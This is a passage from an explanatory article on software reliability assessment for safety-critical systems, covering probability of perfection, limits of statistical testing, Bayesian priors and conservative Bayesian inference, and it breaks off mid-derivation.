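# Probability of perfection and conservative Bayesian inference in software reliability assessment

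## What do "reliable" and "perfect" mean for software?

Software reliability assessment is the practice of estimating how often a program will fail in use. It matters most for safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down nuclear reactors or help to fly aircraft, because regulators want to know the risk before the system goes into service. Assessors can run the program on many realistic cases and count the failures. They can also study its design and code, sometimes with mathematical proof, to seek confidence that it contains no dangerous faults.

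Testing provides evidence about a program's failure rate, while proof supports the claim that it has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, called the corresponding positions "statistical" and "perfectionist" and complained that each side states its requirements in terms that can't be directly compared with the other's. The computer scientist John Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits Bev Littlewood of City University, London, with a way to connect the two, which is to assign a probability to the program being perfect. When assessors can justify only a few such probabilities, conservative Bayesian inference works out the most pessimistic conclusion those probabilities allow.

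### Fixed faults, unpredictable demands

Some nuclear reactors have a program that can shut them down, as part of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B plant does. Such a program reads temperatures, pressures and coolant flow, and sends the signal that stops the reaction when the readings leave the safe range. A *demand* is an occasion when the state of the plant requires a shutdown. A *failure* is a demand on which the program does not send the signal. A *fault* is the defect in the requirements, design or code that causes the failure. For example, a programmer might overlook the case where the pressure drops while a temperature sensor is running its self-test, so that the program hangs when this happens.

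That fault is there from the first day. Software does not wear out, and the program will hang every time this combination occurs and at no other time. Engineers call such failures "systematic", in contrast to the "random" failures of a worn valve. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the term very misleading. The term describes how a fault turns into a failure, but the plant's operators see a sequence of failures over time, and nobody can predict when a pressure drop will next coincide with a self-test. It can even be hard to see that the same conditions always cause a failure, since it may also depend on what other programs were doing on the same computer.

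The *operational profile* gives each possible demand its probability in real use. If pressure drops during a self-test make up one in every 1,000 demands, and the program has no other fault, then its *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is 0.001. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the general rule as a sum over all demands x:

pfd = Σ P(x) × F(x)

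Here P(x) is the probability of demand x under the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. F is deterministic, so the only randomness is in which demand occurs.

A pfd therefore describes a program in a particular setting. If the same program were moved to a plant whose sensors test themselves ten times as often, its pfd could rise to 0.01 with no change to the code. The number of faults is a poor guide to reliability. An IBM study of nine large software products found that about a third of the observed faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of those would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that shows up every five years would lower it by 0.2.

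Software errors can be treated as random because a program's surroundings feed it an unpredictable stream of inputs. Butler and Finelli make this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, in answer to the objection that software reliability is in one sense meaningless because "software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". Zhao adds that the assessor does not know the function F, so even with a complete forecast of the coming demands, they would not know which ones the program will mishandle.

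### Perfect and correct

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program perfect if it will never fail, however long it is in use. Only critical failures count, meaning violations of the safety properties that the wider system depends on. The shutdown program is perfect if there is no demand on which it would withhold the signal. (They leave hardware breakdowns out of the account, as a smaller and better understood problem.)

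They deliberately avoid the word "correct", which means agreeing with a specification. A program can be correct or perfect without being both. Suppose an engineer misreads the safety analysis and writes a specification that lets the pressure fall too far before the reactor shuts down. A program that follows this specification exactly is correct, but it will let the reactor run into danger. Another program might be perfect but incorrect because it shuts the reactor down every time it should, yet puts the wrong date in its log, against the specification.

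The misread safety analysis is the more worrying case, because Rushby considers wrong requirements the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He and Littlewood therefore take the critical properties from the safety analysis of the whole system, not from the component's detailed requirements, and their mathematics refers to those properties as they should have been. This means nobody can prove perfection outright. A proof can show that a program meets its written requirements, but someone still has to judge whether those requirements are right.

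Perfection also differs in kind from a very low pfd. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) explains the difference using the set of inputs on which a program fails. Verification aims to establish whether this set is empty, while reliability estimation is concerned with how probable those inputs are in use. The paper's example is a small safety monitor with a fault that can take effect only on input values of 50 or more. A single failing value would make the monitor imperfect, but inputs that large have a total probability of only about 0.0057 in use, so it is right at least 99.43% of the time even if it fails on all of them.

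A change of operational profile weakens a claim of perfection less than a claim about pfd. If demands occur with different frequencies, the pfd changes and old test results may no longer apply. But if no demand causes the software to fail, this remains true at any frequencies, provided that the new setting brings no kind of demand that the original analysis left out.

### One equation for both

Rushby joins the two ideas with the formula for total probability. A program is either perfect or imperfect, so the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand is

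P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect program does not fail, so the first product is zero. What remains is

pfd = probability of imperfection × pfd if imperfect.

Suppose the assessor puts the probability of imperfection at 0.01 and thinks the program would fail on 0.001 of demands if it is imperfect. The probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

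The assessor assumes that this program either never fails (99 chances in 100) or fails about once in 1,000 demands (1 chance in 100). Averaging the two gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure on the next demand. Over its whole working life, however, the program will probably never fail, whereas one that really did fail once per 100,000 demands would certainly fail now and then.

An assessor with no idea of the second factor can set it to 1, the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect program fails every time. The pfd is then at most 0.01. Bertolino and Strigini give a real example of such a program, the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which its makers delivered with a defect that was certain to lose the mission.

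### Uncertainty in the world and about the world

To interpret the 0.01 and the 0.001, we need to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which Littlewood and Rushby explain with a coin. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair can't predict the next toss. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world, and further study cannot reduce it. If the coin's bias is unknown, there is also uncertainty about the chance of heads. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, and evidence reduces it. For the shutdown program, the uncertainty about which demand comes next is aleatory, while the assessor's doubt about the true pfd is epistemic.

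Bayes' rule determines how evidence should change such doubts. Suppose the assessor's *prior* probabilities are 0.1 that the coin has two heads and 0.9 that it is fair. Five tosses then all land heads. This result is certain with a two-headed coin and has probability 1/32 with a fair one. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the result gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the two-headed coin and 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.028 for the fair one. The *posterior* probability that the coin has two heads is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.028), or about 0.78.

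The chance of tails on the next toss has dropped from 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to about 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11. This calculation has the same form as the equation for pfd, with tails corresponding to failure and the two-headed coin to the perfect program. A single tail would have shown that the coin was not two-headed, just as a single critical failure in testing shows that a program is not perfect.

The example makes testing look more effective than it would be for the shutdown program, however, because a fair coin usually lands tails within a few tosses. If the alternative were a coin that lands tails once in 1,000 tosses, which is closer to the shutdown program, five heads would raise the probability of two heads from 10% to only about 10.05%. In a set of lecture slides, Rushby mentions other sources of evidence about a coin, including its manufacture and the historical record of similar coins. Evidence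 from manufacture can be strong enough that tosses are hardly needed, as when someone has watched the mint stamp heads on both sides.

A real program's pfd could be any number from 0 to 1, so the prior is a distribution over that whole range. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list evidence that can justify a prior, such as successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development team. They also note that a cautious assessor might state probabilities only for ranges of pfd supported by strong evidence and leave the rest of the prior unspecified. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from such a partly specified prior.

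Epistemic doubt also complicates the equation for pfd, because the assessor's two numbers may be correlated. Suppose the assessor thinks the developers were equally likely to have been careful or sloppy. If they were careful, the probability of imperfection is 0.001 and the pfd if imperfect is 0.0001. If they were sloppy, the numbers are 0.019 and 0.0019. The averages are 0.01 and 0.001, as before, but the correct pfd is the average of the two products, about 0.000018, which is nearly twice the product of the averages. Rushby expects beliefs about the two factors to depend on each other in most cases. Setting the second factor to 1 leaves only one number to argue about, so this pessimistic option is more attractive than it first looked.

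### Proof and the safety case

In formal verification, as Rushby defines it, engineers specify both the software and the claims about it in a formal language, then prove that the software as specified satisfies the claims. Automated tools generate or check the proof. The claims may range from the absence of certain crashes to full agreement with a detailed specification, so "formally verified" means little unless one knows which claims the engineers proved. Bertolino and Strigini note that even a flawless proof concerns abstract objects and does not cover the physical computer in the plant.

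A *safety case* brings together proofs, test results and all the other evidence. It starts with claims that name the losses to avoid and how rare each must be, then presents evidence about the system and how it was built, and an argument from the evidence to the claims. A claim established for one component can serve as evidence in the case for the whole plant. The ISO/IEC 15026 definition, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), requires the argument to be "reasoned" and "auditable" and to state its assumptions explicitly.

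Researchers disagree about how far confidence in such an argument can be quantified. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a probability for the top-level claim as the ideal for AI developers too, but it reports Graydon and Holloway's conclusion that quantitative methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

### A probability of what?

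A pfd is easily understood as a frequency, the proportion of failures in a very long run of demands. It is not obvious how to interpret a probability of perfection this way, because there is only one program and whether it is perfect does not change from one demand to the next.

One can read a probability of perfection as a degree of belief. On this reading, an assessor who gives the shutdown program a probability of 0.99 is reporting how strongly they believe, given the evidence, that it is perfect. Another assessor with the same evidence might honestly say 0.95.

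Littlewood and Rushby also offer a frequency interpretation, though they admit that one is a little harder to find. They treat the program as a random draw from all the programs that the same kind of development process might have produced for the same problem. The probability of imperfection is the proportion of these programs that are imperfect, with each program weighted by how likely the process was to produce it. Rushby expects this proportion to depend on the difficulty of the problem as well as the quality of the engineering.

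The two readings work together. The frequency is a fact about the process, which the assessor does not know and can only have beliefs about, and the average of those beliefs is the number that goes into the equation. Talk of frequencies also makes it easier to ask people for their beliefs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose asking aircraft certifiers to imagine 100 software systems that have all met a given group of assurance objectives, and to say how many of them might ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. (Asking certifiers is only one of several ways to get a number.)

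The problem is that the population is mostly imaginary. No company writes its shutdown program a hundred times, so somebody has to decide which other projects count as comparable, and a different choice can give a different frequency. The one program that the plant will run has already been drawn, and Butler and Finelli are right that it is either perfect or not. But the assessor doesn't know which, so a probability is still the most they can honestly state, as it would be for a coin that has landed under another person's hand.

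## How much reliability can testing alone demonstrate?

An assessor can run the shutdown program on many demands and count the failures without ever seeing its code. The best possible result is a failure-free record. A longer record supports a claim of a lower failure rate, but the lowest rates that regulators and designers ask for can require centuries of failure-free operation.

### Counting failure-free demands

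Suppose the assessor draws each test demand independently from the operational profile. The program handles any one demand correctly with probability 1 − pfd, so it handles n in a row with probability (1 − pfd)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 chooses n so that a program with a pfd of exactly 0.001 would have only a 1% chance of passing. In general,

(1 − pfd)ⁿ = 1 − confidence,

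and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − pfd).

For 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.001, n is −4.605 / −0.0010005, or 4,603 demands after rounding up. When the pfd is small, ln(1 − pfd) is almost exactly −pfd, so n is about 4.6 divided by the pfd for 99% confidence and 3 divided by the pfd for 95%.

| pfd to demonstrate | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
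|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Asking for a pfd ten times lower makes the test ten times longer, while going from 95% to 99% confidence adds only about half.

Tests of a few thousand demands are practical. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a nuclear reactor whose owner offered to show that its protection software had a pfd no worse than 0.001. The software had to handle all 5,000 demands generated by a simulator, which would choose a type of event, such as a pipe break, and then details such as its size and location. Littlewood writes that the software at Sizewell B went through a test of about 46,000 demands. But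 at one simulated demand per second, 4.6 billion demands would take about 146 years.

These numbers assume that the test produces no failures. Statistically, the reactor's owner could continue testing after one failure and still reach 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.001 after 6,636 demands in total. But no regulator would want to license a safety system with a known fault, so engineers would have to fix it and test the new version. Giving the new version the original test would ignore the successes before the failure, which is cautious, but Littlewood and Wright point out that it would also ignore the failure itself. A developer who kept repeating the test would eventually pass it whatever the pfd, even without fixing anything. They propose counting all the demands so far, so that a failure on the 1,000th demand would require another 5,635 demands without failure.

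A long record of past operation may not count at all toward a reliability claim. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, imagine a client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. That is twice the number needed for 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one per 10 million hours. But the calculation only applies if the client detected every failure and future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones. An operating system's inputs between start-up and shutdown vary so much that the same sequence will hardly ever occur twice, and they can't see how anyone could show that the distributions match.

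### Testing by the hour

Flight-control software processes new inputs ten or more times a second for the whole flight, rather than responding to separate demands, so engineers express its reliability as a failure rate per hour. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which add to the risk.

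Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a somewhat stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion over a 10-hour mission. A system that barely meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once reduces the average time to a failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 reduces it to 114 years, but in their experience the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

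The 114 years is only the expected time to the first failure, and a decision based on one failure would often be wrong. They calculate that a test with a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, and about a 1% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse, has to continue until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A failure-free test at 99% confidence would take 46 billion hours in total, or about 525 years with the same 10,000 copies.

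### Debugging towards a target

Developers normally test a program until it fails, fix the fault and test again, and the gaps between failures tend to grow. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this history and extrapolates it to estimate the reliability of the latest version, so that version doesn't have to be tested from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the successive probabilities lie roughly on a straight line, each about a quarter of the one before. At ten inputs per second, the requirement for the 10-hour mission is a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continues, the program meets this requirement after 23 repairs.

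But the developers can't remove the 23rd bug until it causes a failure. According to the fitted line, that will happen about once in 107 trillion inputs, or once every 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the last bugs in the other five programs, the wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. This calculation favors the growth model, because it assumes that a line fitted to six points still holds when extended across eleven orders of magnitude.

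Even at modest reliability, testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so those that remain are harder to find and removing them helps less.

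Littlewood considers another problem more serious for safety systems: the last repair may have introduced a new fault. Growth models mostly assume that repairs work, or average out the bad ones. The history before the last repair gives no evidence about whether that repair was bad, and there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. He therefore recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the repair, so the sample sizes in the table apply again.

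### Rare demands and fast tests

The enormous times for flight control come partly from the number of inputs it has to handle. Butler and Finelli express the expected test time as

test time = time per test × number of inputs in a mission / allowed failure probability.

For the same 10-hour mission and one-in-a-billion requirement, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is still 1.14 million years at ten inputs per second. It falls to 31.7 years at one input per hour, 1.32 years at one per day, and 16 days at one per month. A system that has to respond very rarely, and that testers can exercise much faster than real time, is therefore an exception to the infeasibility result.

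They don't expect the exception to help much with real-time systems. The flight-control engineer can't choose to have fewer inputs, and programs with more time between inputs usually do more computing on each one. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which may take longer than running the program. Accelerated testing doesn't make the growth models practical either. If the program receives one input per minute and tests run a thousand times faster than real time, A1's developers would still wait 42 years for the last bug they need to remove to appear.

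A reactor's shutdown program is closer to the favourable end, since demands on it are far apart. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that computers have made it practical to obtain useful reliability figures for much small embedded software. Ashmore, then at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had built an automatic test environment and used it on a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, and most of the running time went on the *oracle*, the separate program that checks whether each answer is right.

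A 32-core machine at that speed would run the 4.6 million tests for a pfd of one in a million in under eight minutes, and the 4.6 billion tests for one in a billion in just over five days. Ashmore claims only that millions of tests are easy for many embedded programs. He also calculates that such a machine could test, within a day, all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes/no flags. If the output depends on nothing else, a clean result would show that the program agrees with the oracle on every input, and the operational profile would not matter.

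Testing alone would not show that the oracle is right. Ashmore's oracle was an executable version of the formal specification, so testing against it would not have revealed an error in the specification. He excludes wrong requirements from his argument and assumes that the test hardware behaves like the real hardware. He also does not think the approach suits software whose reliability has to be measured in hours, because 4.6 million hours of testing is barely plausible.

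In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their own argument after 20 years and agree that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Once the number of tests is no longer the obstacle, the main limit is doubt about the test equipment and the oracle. For example, if an assessor sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the oracle and the program are based on the same misunderstanding, more testing will not reduce that doubt, however long it continues.

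### An even chance of surviving as long again

The 99% in the sample-size formula means that the test would catch at least 99% of programs whose pfd is 0.001 or worse. It is not the probability that this particular program has a pfd below 0.001. To calculate that probability, the assessor needs a prior.

Littlewood and Wright use the uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely, to represent someone who knows almost nothing. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' rule multiplies this flat prior by (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the unknown pfd. Rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. If p were known, the chance of surviving m further demands would be (1 − p)ᵐ. Averaging this over the posterior gives

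∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵐ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is just over one half. So however long the program has run without failure, this assessor can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure.

With this prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001, one fewer than in the classical calculation. But the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands is then 4,603/5,603, or about 82%. The assessor can be 99% sure of no failure only for the next 46 demands. This is one reason Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failure in a given number of future demands, since that is what the plant's owner and the regulator want to know.

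Littlewood and Strigini reached the even-chance result first, for software that runs continuously. With a flat prior over failure rates, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. An even chance of running for a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

The uniform prior puts the average pfd at one half before testing, but anyone who has met the developers of a safety system knows more than that prior assumes. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their own prior is also "rather unrealistic". They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to give a program an even chance of surviving a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the test raises the probability of surviving a million hours from 45.8%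 to 50%. In another, the probability is already 49.9% before the test. They conclude that the assessor "must initially believe it was a 10⁶ system".

That conclusion is a little too strong. Passing a test rules out failure during the test, so the probability of long survival is divided by the assessor's prior probability of passing. An assessor who thought the program had only an even chance of lasting 1,000 hours could therefore go from 25% to 50% confidence in long survival. But a safety-critical program that has reached its final test has usually been through years of analysis and debugging, and an assessor who expects it to pass will learn little when it does.

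### What the result rules out

The infeasibility result concerns what an assessor can demonstrate before a system goes into service, using its failure record and no strong prior beliefs. If the requirement is one failure in a billion hours and tests run in real time, no practical test is long enough. Reliability growth models don't change this. Neither does running several separately written versions of the program, because experiments have found that such versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

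Software may be more reliable than testing can demonstrate. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability developers can achieve from the reliability anyone can establish in advance, and notes that some systems have later shown very high reliability in service. Even evidence from service can change abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

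Testing can support a claim about a system's pfd at a given level of confidence, and which claims are affordable depends on the system and the budget. An assessor with money for 4,600 simulated demands can have 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001, or about 37% confidence that it is below 0.0001. Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as a pfd of 0.0001 or 0.00001, though readers have often credited it with one. They call the idea of a single limit for all systems absurd, since systems range from nuclear protection systems that may consist of a few lines of code with no operating system to the huge networks that run air traffic control.

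One way to stay within those limits is to require less reliability from the software. Under 1991 draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry, assessors could never assume a pfd better than 0.0001 for safety-critical software. This *claim limit* makes designers add separate safety mechanisms. The aviation guidance, DO-178B, set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy numbers, and prescribed good development practice instead. Some people have since defended that policy with the infeasibility argument. Littlewood and Strigini reject this use of it, because the difficulty of measuring a failure rate is not evidence that good practice achieves that rate.

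The result also allows for evidence from sources other than running the program. The priors in the calculations above spread belief smoothly over all possible failure rates, so they give no probability to a rate of exactly zero. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argue that efforts to avoid bugs, or to prove that there are none, support the possibility that the rate is zero.

### Does safety need ultra-reliable software?

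Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, compares the failure rates that testing can demonstrate with the accident record of airliners. Suppose testing can show only that each critical system fails less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on an airliner and 50 million flight hours a year worldwide, that test result would be consistent with 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40, from all causes.

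Bishop argues that the usual calculation leaves out two things. A software failure need not cause an accident, because the pilot or a backup may cope. And once a fault has caused a failure, engineers can remove it from every aircraft in the fleet. Suppose they have a probability f of finding and removing the fault after each failure. It then causes 1/f failures on average before it is gone. If there are N dangerous faults and each failure has a probability a of leading to an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

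N × a / f.

The failure rate does not appear in this formula, provided that the airlines ground the fleet after each failure until the engineers have finished their repairs. Bishop's avionics example has one dangerous fault, which engineers have a 0.1 probability of removing after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. The bound is therefore 10 failures and 0.01 accidents. If the fleet keeps flying during repairs that take three months, and the fault causes a failure once in 10,000 hours, the bound rises to 0.021 accidents. Bishop divides this by 16 million operating hours to get 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation target. The 16 million looks like a mistake, because the paper's own formula for fleet growth gives about 8 million hours, which would double the rate. Without fault removal, the rate would be 100 accidents per billion hours.

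The basic bound assumes that there is only one dangerous fault, and with ten such faults it would be ten times higher. Bishop bases this assumption on thorough testing and analysis, not on a measurement. The model also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, which Littlewood thinks nobody can take for granted in a safety system. The low accident rate is an average over the life of the fleet, so the first passengers might face a much higher risk than later ones.

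Bishop calls the approach "potentially controversial" and acknowledges that safety standards did not allow arguments of this kind and regulators did not accept them. He suggests that the approach might be more acceptable as support for a claim that the critical parts of the software contain no faults. In the avionics example, even if that claim is false, there is about a 98% chance that the remaining fault never causes an accident.

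## How does a chance of perfection change what a failure-free record can show?

With a uniform prior, which gives no probability to a pfd of exactly zero, even a very long failure-free record leaves only about an even chance that the program will run as long again without failing. An assessor who has studied a proof of the shutdown program may think there is a real chance that it is perfect. This belief matters more the further ahead the assessor has to predict.

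### Surviving a whole lifetime

Bertolino and Strigini put the statistical and the perfectionist claims into the same terms by asking how likely a program is to get through its whole working life. A program can survive n demands in two ways. It may be perfect, or it may be imperfect and happen to handle all n demands correctly. If q is its pfd when it is imperfect, and the demands are independent, then

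P(survives n demands) = P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. With a 0.9 probability of perfection and q = 0.001, the chance of surviving 1,000 demands is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368, or about 93.7%. For 10,000 demands it is just above 90%, and it never falls below 90% however long the program runs. A pfd above zero, however small, provides no such floor, because (1 − q)ⁿ approaches zero as n grows.

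How soon that happens depends on the system. Bertolino and Strigini compare a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years, an airliner type with 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, and a car model with a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for 10 years. They count each flight or trip as one demand.

| System | Demands in its lifetime | Chance of no failure if pfd is 0.001 | If pfd is one in 10 million | If pfd is one in a billion |
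|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Airliner type | 3.6 million | almost 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Car model | 3 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

A 0.9 probability of perfection would guarantee at least 90% in every row. The reactor hardly needs this guarantee, because a few thousand test demands can support a pfd of 0.001, but the airliner does. Aviation rules require that catastrophic equipment failures be "not anticipated to occur" in the life of all aircraft of one type, and Bertolino and Strigini suppose this means a chance below 10%. A pfd of one in 10 million would take tens of millions of test flights to demonstrate and would still be too high, but 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous defects would be enough.

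Rushby and colleagues think this could explain how aircraft certification works. Under the guidance DO-178C, the most critical software must meet 71 assurance objectives, and software at the lowest level they list must meet 26. Much of this work is examining requirements and code, which does not measure a failure rate. But if it makes certifiers more confident that the software has no faults, it supports a prediction about the whole life of the fleet. They present this as a theory, with experiments to test whether the numbers work and whether certifiers find it plausible. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, also recommends using confidence in the absence of faults to estimate long-run survival.

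A pfd very close to zero is sometimes enough. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) also covers this case. If the 0.9 probability belongs to a pfd of one in a billion instead of zero, the floor for the airliner drops only from 90% to 89.7%, but the floor for the car drops to about 4.5%.

The assessor also cannot learn from the floor how bad an imperfect program would be. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that anyone would accept avionics software with a 10% chance of containing faults if those faults might cause a catastrophe on one flight in 100. Bertolino and Strigini mention a real example of a fault that frequent, a bug in the first Space Shuttle software that had a more than 1 in 100 chance of upsetting synchronisation at start-up. A modest failure-free record can make a fault like that very unlikely, even though the record is far too short to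 demonstrate a pfd of one in a billion.

### Stating only part of a prior

By Bayes' rule, a failure-free record raises the probability that the program is perfect. The size of the increase depends on how often the assessor expected an imperfect program to fail, which few people can say. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software has worked with comparatively few products, hardly any of which failed on most demands, and does not know the true probability of failure on demand (pfd) of the good ones.

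Picking a prior that looks cautious does not solve this. Suppose two assessors both give the shutdown program a 0.9 probability of perfection. The first spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all possible pfds, so that an imperfect program fails on half of all demands on average. The second thinks that an imperfect program would have a pfd of 0.00072. The first assessor sounds far more pessimistic, but after 1,000 failure-free demands, the first puts the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 at about 0.006%, while the second puts it at 2.6%. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of the uniform prior "deceptive". Nearly all the imperfect programs the first assessor had in mind would have failed early in the test, so under that prior a program that passes is almost certainly perfect.

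In *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that their evidence can justify, such as a 0.9 probability of perfection, instead of choosing between these priors. They update every prior that agrees with those beliefs on the same record and take the worst result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) expresses this result as an infimum, or greatest lower bound, over the set of all consistent priors.

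It is usually possible to find the worst prior mathematically, without updating infinitely many priors one by one. The worst prior is the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after it is updated on the failure-free record. As the example of the two assessors shows, that prior may look quite mild before the update.

### From one belief to a safe number

The early work on CBI grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B. The plant's main protection software was originally required to have a pfd no worse than 0.0001, but the experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second means of shutdown. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011)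 recall that people at one stage seemed to reason that, because they were reasonably confident of 0.0001, they could claim only 0.001 and treat that number as true. The paper investigates whether such reasoning is ever sound.

Suppose the assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no higher than y, and can say nothing else about it. The probability that the program fails on the next demand is the average of the pfd over the assessor's prior. To make this average as high as possible, we put each part of the probability at the highest pfd that the stated belief allows. The 1 − x goes to y, and the x goes to 1, meaning a program that fails every time. The average is then

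(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

A claim of 0.001 that rests on y = 0.0001 requires x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001. This gives x = 0.0009 / 0.9999, or about 0.0009, so the assessor must be about 99.91% confident that the pfd is below 0.0001. Experts who could not agree on that figure were presumably nowhere near 99.91% confident. Choosing a smaller y hardly helps, because the doubt x on its own must not exceed 0.001. An assessor with 99% confidence in even a very strong claim cannot get the bound below 0.01.

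Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing, but it improves quickly with testing. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.0105 before any test, and 0.00057 after only 50 failure-free demands. The worst case before testing assigns the remaining 1% of probability to a program that fails every time, which a single success rules out. After 50 successes, the worst case assigns that 1% to a pfd of about 0.02, which is low enough for the program to have had a fair chance of passing.

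From then on, the bound gets closer to 0.0005 but never falls below it, even after a billion successes, because the assessor's 99% confidence might all rest on a pfd of exactly 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would find this bound too conservative. The assessor could state a second belief about some much smaller pfd, but people are poor at judging such extreme probabilities. The researchers think experts would be more comfortable saying that the system is so simple, and the verification so thorough, that the developers may have got it completely right.

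If 0.9 of the 0.99 is a probability of perfection, the worst-case probability of failure before testing falls only from 0.0105 to 0.0100. But after 1,000 failure-free demands, their formula gives 0.000032, compared with 0.000504 for the assessor who did not mention perfection.

### Perfect, or as bad as the record allows

Strigini and Povyakalo ask what an assessor can conclude from only the probability of perfection, a. The remaining probability, 1 − a, may be distributed in any way over probabilities of failure above zero. The program has handled n demands without failure, and the assessor wants the probability that it will handle the next m without failure.

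They first prove that the worst prior gives all imperfect programs the same pfd. A prior with many possible pfds can be replaced by one with a single pfd, chosen so that an imperfect program has the same chance of passing the n demands. The failure-free record then leads to the same probability of perfection under both priors. But when many pfds are possible, the imperfect programs that pass tend to be those with lower pfds, so they are more likely to keep working. The predicted survival is therefore lower or equal under the single-pfd prior.

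If this single pfd is q, Bayes' rule gives

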